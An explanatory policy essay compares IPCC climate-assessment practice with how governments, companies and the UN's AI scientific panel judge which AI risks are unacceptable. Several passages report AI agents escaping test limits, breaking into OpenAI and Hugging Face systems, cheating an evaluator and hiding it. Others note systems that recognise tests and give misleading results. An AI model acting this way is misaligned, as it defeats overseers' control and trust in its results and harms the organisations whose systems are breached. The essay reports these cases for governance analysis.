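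If the IPCC's reports were delayed, the stocktake would still have other science to draw on. In the first one, governments used reports by the UN Environment Programme and the International Energy Agency alongside the IPCC's. But governments don't approve those reports line by line, so they can reject them more easily. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the climate convention, expects that IPCC reports in 2028 would put more pressure on countries without changing their basic interests. Even on the fastest schedule, the impacts and mitigation reports would come out after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

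The timing problem will return whatever governments decide, because IPCC assessments take about seven years and stocktakes happen every five. In 2017 the IPCC considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake, but the group that studied these options could not agree on any of them. Special reports look the most promising, since they could give negotiators approved findings on time while leaving authors in poorer countries more time for the full assessment.

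## Who now decides which AI risks are unacceptable?

No global treaty commits governments to preventing a dangerous level of AI risk in the way Article 2 does for climate change. The United Nations has had a scientific panel on AI since 2025, but it has not set an acceptable level of risk. Legislatures, companies and individual government departments decide what is acceptable, and their standards differ widely.

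### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), the panel hopes to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It writes annual reports and shorter thematic briefs for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026.

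In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) adopts the IPCC's formula, describing its mandate as scientific and its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". But governments do not approve what it writes. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Delegations therefore cannot delete sentences they find awkward, but governments have not committed themselves to any of the findings.

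The "Scope of mandate" section of the preliminary report deals only with military uses of AI, which the General Assembly told the panel to exclude. It does not address who should judge whether a risk is acceptable.

The members use the word "catastrophic" at two important points without defining it. In the executive summary, they warn that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their first example is novices using AI for malicious purposes, in fields that range from fraud to biotechnology. A wave of credit card fraud and an engineered pandemic would both fit that description. Later, they say they want to ensure that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". This would rule out most powerful AI systems if "potential" means any chance at all, but it might rule out none if the word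 means a high probability.

That sentence is also close to a recommendation, and so are others. The members write that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are a change that "demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They also advise governments to worry less about moderating content and more about how companies design the systems that spread it. These statements go further than reporting evidence, even if many readers would agree with them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives the central warning as the failure of safeguards to keep pace with capabilities. Even that warning depends partly on how safe people want AI to be.

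The September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is more careful. The UN's summary of it describes how AI agents escaped the limits that OpenAI had set for cybersecurity training and tests between May and July. The agents got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

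In the brief, "loss of control" means that people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This is clearer than "catastrophic", but it describes a situation, not an amount of harm. An agent that nobody could stop would qualify whether it sent spam for an hour or shut down a country's power grid. The members give no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and they do not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. They report that some experts find human extinction plausible while others consider it highly unlikely.

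The summary presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options "rather than issuing recommendations". This distinction was lost on the day of publication. The press release quoted a panel member, Qinghua Lu, saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service then reported that the panel had "called" for safeguards to be adapted, in a story that Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

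### Is the panel's definition of AI political?

The UN panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this wording is political because it leaves out the people who build the systems. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The UN panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives.

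If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, someone who thinks of it as a machine that learned and acted may ask what went wrong inside it. Someone who thinks of it as a product with an objective will ask whether the company trained it to keep users talking, and may want to hold the company responsible.

The wording probably matters less than Salvaggio fears. Elsewhere, the panel's report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges. The EU AI Act's definition also omits who sets the objectives, yet the act places many duties on the companies that supply AI. Such a definition therefore need not protect developers, though the panel's could if other governments copied it into law without similar duties.

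Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a related criticism of the September brief. They object that the panel chose this incident as its first subject and emphasised the agents' goals over the conduct of the company that built and tested them. In their view, liability for corporate misbehaviour is already enough reason to act, without appeal to disputed predictions of catastrophe.

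The two sides agree on much of what happened. The panel's press release also says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The two sides disagree about what to worry about next. That is partly an empirical question, because better security may or may not contain more capable agents. The panel's choice of subject was a value judgment, as any choice would have been.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms, though. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It therefore has far too little reason to be careful. Tucker and colleagues quote the brief's acknowledgement that some losses may be too large for one firm to cover.

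### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated representatives to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The listed countries include China but not the United States.

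The experts describe what could go wrong and how strong the evidence is, but they do not endorse any policy or set an acceptable level of risk. They report wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. But they did have to choose a subject, and the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems. Someone more concerned about biased software that banks or police forces already use might have chosen differently.

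Both groups also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because the UN panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report and the two share a chair. When a government should act depends on how it weighs a needless restriction against a preventable disaster.

### Who draws the lines?

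The table compares five ways in which legislatures, companies and governments have tried to decide which AI risks are unacceptable.

| Decision | Criterion | Who chose it | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices banned by the EU AI Act (2024) | Conflict with EU values and fundamental rights, in some cases with a test of significant harm | The European Parliament and EU governments, from a European Commission proposal | Yes, in the act's introductory recitals |
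| California's definition of catastrophic risk (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The state legislature and governor | For the law, but not for the two figures |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Mostly what a model can do, such as help to make a biological weapon | Each company | Some, in varying detail |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "Acceptance criteria" that each company sets for itself | Each company, under rules written by independent experts | Companies must justify their criteria to EU officials, but need not publish everything |
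| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models (June 2026) | Unclear | The US Commerce Department | The administration has withheld its testing framework |

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act banned eight kinds of practice. They include social scoring, in which an organization rates people by their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated settings. The Act also bars employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In the recitals, legislators justified the bans by saying that such practices violate human dignity, equality and other values. This is clearly a value judgment, and it did not require them to estimate how many people each practice would hurt. But they still weighed benefits against harms when they made exceptions to some bans. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a missing child.

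California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines catastrophic risk using numerical thresholds for harm. A model poses such a risk if it could contribute materially to harm above those thresholds by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. The act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not ban models that pose them.

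The figures are easy to apply but hard to justify. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that used 100 deaths or serious injuries, and no research could show that 50 is the better number. The single-incident requirement has a larger effect on what counts as catastrophic. A chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate suicides would not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, even though 1,000 deaths is 20 times the threshold. The UN panel reports that severe mental health incidents linked to flattering chatbots have already included deaths. California regulates companion chatbots under another law, so its legislators have addressed these harms as a separate category of risk.

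### Thresholds set by companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), 27 countries and the EU also said they would define such thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025. The governments did not agree on any in time.

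Most companies define their thresholds by capability, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how often people will misuse it. A company might decide, for example, that it needs stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice produce a known pathogen. That decision depends on assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how many deaths would be too many, but the company can set the threshold without stating them.

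OpenAI is unusually explicit about the scale of harm. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both this definition and California's sound reasonable, but an attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under California's and not as severe under OpenAI's. The company still has to comply with California's law.

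The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in July 2026 that companies still set these thresholds without standardized evaluation or external verification. Companies also design most of the tests and choose most of the data that government experts see. A developer that wants to release a model can therefore influence both the threshold and the measurement.

The EU's code of practice addresses part of this problem. It covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must set measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin, and explain to the EU's AI Office why their criteria are appropriate. They must not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But the code does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could sign it and choose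 quite different levels. The public may see only a summary of the reasoning, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

### Decisions about single models

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

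Deciding case by case has some advantages. Officials can act within days, while a legislature may take years, and they can use secret intelligence. Publishing exactly what makes a model dangerous could also help attackers. But a government can keep the evidence secret and still publish its standard. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two models failed a test in June that they passed in July or officials changed their minds, and other developers don't know how to avoid the same treatment.

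### The 2025 threshold recommendations

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to give governments and companies something more definite. They held a workshop and a roundtable with outside experts and proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, which run roughly as follows:

| Risk | The risk becomes intolerable if a model |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and manuals |
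| Cyberattacks | can help to create new or highly sophisticated attacks, or changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop |
| Autonomy | can copy itself or escape, or substantially speeds up AI research |
| Persuasion and manipulation | beats existing methods of stealing information and identities for fraud, or spreads misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive the people who test it |
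| Toxic content | produces illegal content on request, or helps to incite large-scale violence |
| Discrimination | exceeds industry standards for bias and treats groups substantially differently |
| Economic disruption | can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate remedies, leaving large groups destitute |

Five of the eight thresholds depend on the word "substantial" or "substantially". In their discussion of weapons and other dangerous capabilities, Raman and colleagues define it only as "something greater than detectable". Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Raman and colleagues say they are not drawing red lines themselves. Their examples of more exact thresholds, such as a rise of "x%" in the reach of misinformation, leave the numbers for regulators to fill in.

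The most precise figure is for discrimination, where a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 for two groups' outcomes typically indicates little significant disparity. A bank that approved 60% of loan applications from one group and 45% from another would have a ratio of 0.75, outside that range. US employment regulators have used a similar four-fifths rule since the 1970s, so this figure draws on decades of practice, while nobody has comparable experience with AI-assisted biological attacks.

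Raman and colleagues' advice on uncertainty is easier to apply. Suppose a regulator says a model must not raise novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points. A trial finds an increase of 12 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 21. The model passes if the regulator uses the average but fails if the regulator uses the top of the interval. Because the interval includes the 20-point limit, Raman and colleagues would see a reason to run a larger trial. With four times as many participants, the interval would be about half as wide. If the average stayed at 12, the interval would run from 7.5 to 16.5, and the model would pass either way. They generally prefer to err on the side of safety, which is itself a judgment about which mistake is worse.

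They also warn against comparing each new model only with the last one. If each release is allowed to add 5% to the risk of an attack, no single step looks alarming, but ten releases could raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A company cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so for these models they suggest setting the threshold well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway.

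The conservative thresholds may already be too low to guide decisions. The UN panel reported in July 2026 that AI developers were using AI to write 75% of their new code, which arguably counts as speeding up AI research substantially. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also tried to deceive an evaluator. Companies have nevertheless continued to develop and release models. They may be taking intolerable risks, or the thresholds may not have described intolerable risks in the first place. Raman and colleagues partly allow for the second possibility, since they say that crossing a threshold may sometimes call for stronger safeguards rather than a halt.

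They are firmer about who should decide. They argue that governments should set explicit limits on harm because companies, industries and countries differ in how much risk they will accept, and damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. In a survey they cite, 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Almost 97% thought it was technically feasible to halt the development or deployment of a model as soon as it crossed a threshold.

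## Which climate practices would work for AI risk, and which would not?

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an independent panel on AI modelled on the IPCC in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published on Suleyman's website. After that year's summit in Britain revived the idea, the Competitive Enterprise Institute opposed it in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The UN has since created a panel, but it copied only some of the IPCC's practices. Some IPCC practices suit AI much better than others.

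### Leaving the acceptable level to governments

Any scientific panel can state that the acceptable level of risk is a political choice. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), says the AI panel will not set rules or prescribe policy. The practice is older than the IPCC. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, describe a UN committee that has assessed the dangers of radiation since 1955. It leaves standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which use its findings to write them.

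That arrangement works because somebody is ready to make the decision. AI has no equivalent of Article 2 that obliges anyone to make it. If an AI panel says that governments must decide how much risk to accept, and they do not, the companies' own thresholds remain in force.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to act, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle. They accept that experts disagree on the probability of human extinction from AI, and rely on general agreement that it is above zero. That is a weak premise, because almost any disaster has a probability above zero. Even if a court accepted the duty, it would still have to decide how much risk states may leave in place.

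Some proposals also blur the line between assessing a risk and deciding whether to accept it. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from Oxford, proposed that the panel's work be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden". But it also proposed asking one of the panel's working groups for an agreed definition of risk and possible thresholds, and setting a threshold requires a judgment about how much harm is tolerable.

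Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, draws a better line between questions for scientists and questions for policymakers. He wants researchers at NeurIPS, the largest annual conference on AI research, to seek agreement on which tests of AI models are trustworthy and what they cost. He leaves policymakers to decide how much testing to demand from companies, because that depends partly on things outside science.

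### Several concerns, but no temperature

Showing different kinds of AI harm side by side is fairly easy. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts used the Delphi method to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, judging the probability and severity of each risk separately. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the risks range from familiar problems such as discrimination and fraud to the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

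No AI version of the burning embers diagram appears to exist, and the experts' ratings may be the closest thing to one. But they have no equivalent of the diagram's temperature axis. They show which harms the experts fear most over the next five years, but not how each risk would grow if developers built more capable systems.

Temperature suits the climate diagram unusually well because anyone can measure it, every country's emissions affect the same global average, and it drives the risks in all five reasons for concern. Each of the obvious candidates for an equivalent measure in AI lacks at least one of these properties.

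One candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but Bommasani reports that researchers disagree about whether it is a good enough guide to risk. A better training method can produce the same abilities with less compute, and compute doesn't measure a model's safeguards.

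Another measure is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which this length doubled every four to seven months for certain software tasks. A government might learn something about cyberattacks from this measure, but very little about discrimination, since a simple program for sorting job applications can be as biased as an advanced one.

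*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the search for one axis is likely to fail. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, the paper describes a model's capabilities as a source of risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. An AI diagram would therefore need a different axis for each column, and readers could no longer compare concerns by drawing one line across the page.

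Someone would also have to choose the columns. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel covered catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems much more fully than the harms of existing systems, and never explained how it ranked them. Equal columns would at least make such a choice easier to see.

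### An illustration: AI-assisted cyberattacks

The column described here is an invented example that applies the IPCC's colours to AI-assisted cyberattacks. No panel has assessed it.

The axis could show the best model's score on a hacking benchmark, a standard set of test problems. But scores stop at 100%, while real attackers can keep improving. The experts at the workshop also thought benchmarks show whether a capability exists but little about how much harm it would do. A paper on "tripwire" capabilities from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, suggests more meaningful markers. One is the ability to "dramatically uplift" a moderately resourced state's hacking, though someone would need to define "dramatically" before putting it on an axis.

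Uplift, meaning how much more attackers achieve with AI than without it, would make a better axis. Researchers could ask volunteers to break into a simulated company network. If 10% succeeded without AI and 30% with it, the uplift would be 3. AI developers already run similar trials with novice hackers. The column would have to assume today's defences, much as the IPCC assumes little new adaptation, so it would overstate the danger if defenders used AI to fix weaknesses faster.

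| Transition | What investigators could establish | What somebody would have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| White to yellow | Whether AI has caused attacks that would otherwise have failed | How confident the investigators must be |
| Yellow to red | How many such attacks occur, what they cost and whom they hit | How much harm is "severe and widespread" |
| Red to purple | Whether victims recover and defenders can keep up | How much lasting harm is significant, and how much defence people should pay for |

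The change from white to yellow could rest on detected and attributed harm, as it does for climate. Suppose a country normally records about 1,000 serious attacks a year, give or take 50, and then records 1,200. Normal variation would not explain this increase, so investigators have detected a change. They then examine a random sample of 100 of these attacks and conclude that 15 would have failed without AI. This implies that about 180 of the 1,200 attacks are attributable to AI, which is close to the increase of 200.

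Real records do not yet allow this calculation. Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities leave out AI's role even when other sources confirm it. As attackers come to use AI routinely, there will also be fewer attacks without it to compare against. Climate scientists cannot observe an Earth without emissions either, but they can use well-understood physics to simulate one much more accurately than anyone can simulate criminals' decisions.

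The column has probably begun to turn yellow anyway. The UN panel reports documented cases of criminals using AI in cyberattacks, and the break-in at Hugging Face is easy to attribute to AI because AI agents chose the individual steps.

Turning the column red requires a standard of severity. If AI helped criminals carry out 10,000 attacks in a year that cost small firms $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion. A standard of $1 billion a year would make the column red. On the same evidence, California's standard of $1 billion in a single incident would leave it yellow.

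To rate a risk purple, the highest level, the IPCC also asks whether the harm is irreversible and whether people can adapt. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, but it cannot make stolen medical records secret again. Security experts can establish both facts, but they cannot settle by research how many stolen records would justify the highest rating.

### Publishing what counts as severe

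Publishing criteria for severity is the practice that transfers best, because a panel can do it without a treaty or a common axis. Such criteria are also badly needed. Jackson and colleagues note that companies' phrases, such as "meaningful uplift", are too vague to enforce consistently.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) proposes standard risk tiers that companies and governments could share. The tiers would link dangerous capabilities to expected harm, using numbers where possible and systematic descriptions elsewhere. Similarly, some IPCC teams in 2022 set numerical thresholds for severe harm, while others described it in words.

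AI raises a secrecy problem that climate change mostly does not, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone attack a power grid might help an attacker. Participants at the workshop suggested publishing general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. The severity standard need not be secret, though, since telling the public that 1,000 deaths counts as severe does not teach anyone how to cause them.

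An AI panel could judge how bad an AI catastrophe would be even though none has happened yet. IPCC authors judged future economic losses by comparing them with recessions, and the panel could use past blackouts or epidemics in the same way, since 1,000 deaths are equally bad whatever caused them. The lack of past AI catastrophes does make it hard to estimate the probability of one.

### Assessing a limit that governments choose

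In 2018 the IPCC could compare 1.5°C with 2°C because governments had supplied both numbers. Governments could request a similar comparison for AI without first agreeing on a treaty. They could pick two provisional limits on the yearly chance of an AI disaster and ask a panel what it would take to stay within each.

Jackson and colleagues describe a method that could produce the estimates. Analysts work out how often attackers try something, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. They start with the risk without AI and then estimate how much AI changes each part. Suppose 200 groups a year try to attack power grids, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is

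1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, this becomes

1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A safeguard that brought the attempts back down to 200 would reduce the chance to about 33%. A government with a limit of 40% would accept that, while one with a limit of 20% would want a further reduction. The panel could do the calculation for both governments without choosing between their limits.

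Experts would have to guess most of the inputs to a model of AI catastrophe. Insurers can compare flood models with records of past floods, but nobody can yet check an AI catastrophe model against outcomes. Such models also cover only the scenarios their builders thought of. Workshop participants therefore warned that many of these models may give only a lower bound on the risk, which makes them a poor basis for declaring that a risk is within a limit.

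Governments would not get a ready-made limit from experts either. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that several groups should be involved in setting thresholds, but were divided on how to set them and how many there should be.

Asking a panel only to rank safeguards might work better than asking it to estimate the total risk. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can disagree widely about the total damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. A panel that cannot say whether the yearly risk is 5% or 50% may still be able to tell governments which of three safeguards to require first.

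### Private evidence that soon goes out of date

Climate scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission, but AI companies control much of the evidence about their own products. Outsiders often cannot see how a company trained a model, what its internal tests found or how criminals have tried to use it. In a proposal for the UN, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that a panel that relies on peer-reviewed research is more rigorous but misses the most current information, which companies hold privately.

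Relying on the companies creates a different problem. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel criticizes developers for assessing their own systems but bases many of its claims about capabilities on developers' evidence. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies (Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations). Morse and colleagues proposed barring people with direct industry ties from the main expert committee, consulting companies through a separate council and allowing up to three industry experts in each working group.

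That would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would not oblige a company to disclose anything. Jackson and colleagues suggest legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith. They also point to NASA's aviation reporting system, created because companies hesitated to give data directly to their regulators. Voluntary reporting may work for accidents that every airline wants to prevent, but it seems less likely to work for a test result that could delay a company's most valuable product. Governments would therefore probably have to require some disclosures by law.

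Even complete data would soon be out of date. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months, it would double 12 times over a seven-year IPCC cycle, growing more than 4,000-fold. The UN panel's yearly schedule should help, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first full report in 2027. According to Oweke, the briefs the panel publishes between reports receive less scientific scrutiny. The workshop's participants generally favoured updating risk models whenever the evidence changes substantially, such as when a company releases a much more capable model, instead of only on a fixed schedule.

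Measurement is also less reliable for AI than in climate science, where observing an ice sheet doesn't change how fast it melts. The UN panel warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognizing tests and producing misleading results.

### Was climate science any more settled in 1992?

Supporters of an international objective for AI can reply that governments did not wait for settled science before agreeing to Article 2. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's website, recounts that the IPCC did not report "a discernible human influence on global climate" until 1995, three years after governments adopted the convention. Bommasani adds that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and reached consensus only through sustained work.

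Governments can agree on a goal before they reach consensus on what it means. Article 2 of the UN climate convention set the goal of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate without giving or needing a numerical limit. Governments could likewise agree to prevent "dangerous" loss of control over AI and argue later about what that means.

The IPCC's example is only limited evidence that an AI panel could do similar work. In 1992 scientists disagreed about how much and how soon the world would warm, but they knew that carbon dioxide traps heat and could measure its concentration. AI researchers lack a comparable theory of how more capable systems would lead to a catastrophe, and some doubt that such systems would cause one.

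Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which a search for consensus also tends to leave out, as happened with the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. Averaging the experts' views would not help much. If half put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, the average is about 10%, which none of them believes. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to present the competing positions, with the evidence and confidence behind each, instead of the "broad consensus" of its preliminary report.

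Experts who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to investigate it. Bommasani's example is the growing agreement that researchers should judge openly released models by how much risk they add, given what people can already do. He suggests that NeurIPS set up a permanent working group, invite papers on disputed policy questions and hold debates, with surveys before and after to see whether anyone changes their mind. These would take few resources to try. But the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies, as he acknowledges, and its attendees cannot speak for everyone AI might harm.

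### Should governments approve the summary?

Proposals for AI disagree about government approval more than about any other IPCC practice. Approval makes a report harder for governments to disown, so the Carnegie Endowment recommended that the UN produce periodic reports with deep involvement from member states. Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agriculture that lacked broad political support. More than 400 experts worked on it between 2005 and 2008, but the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result, which had criticized industrial farming.

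The experts at the risk-modelling workshop saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body but worried about political pressure to play risks down. That pressure could be severe in AI, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and under the IPCC's consensus rule either government could block a sentence about them. Annual reports would also leave little time for negotiations like the IPCC's, some of which have lasted all night.

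According to Oweke, when the UN panel was being designed, developing countries wanted a limited role for governments in guiding its administration and more say in nominating experts, while rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The rich countries largely prevailed, so the panel can publish quickly and frankly, but most governments have little stake in its findings.

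Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 states would review the annual report, with the experts' text as the default. Changing any wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states, and a state that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote. This would stop a single government from deleting a finding, as it effectively can at the IPCC. But 27 states could still delete a true finding, because the proposal does not give the authors a veto. An AI panel that adopted the two-thirds rule should also give its authors a veto, as the IPCC does.

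The footnotes may be the most useful part of the idea. When governments must reach consensus, they usually settle an objection by softening the wording, so readers don't see that anyone objected. A footnote would show which government objected and to what, and readers could judge whether it was disputing the evidence or the level of risk.
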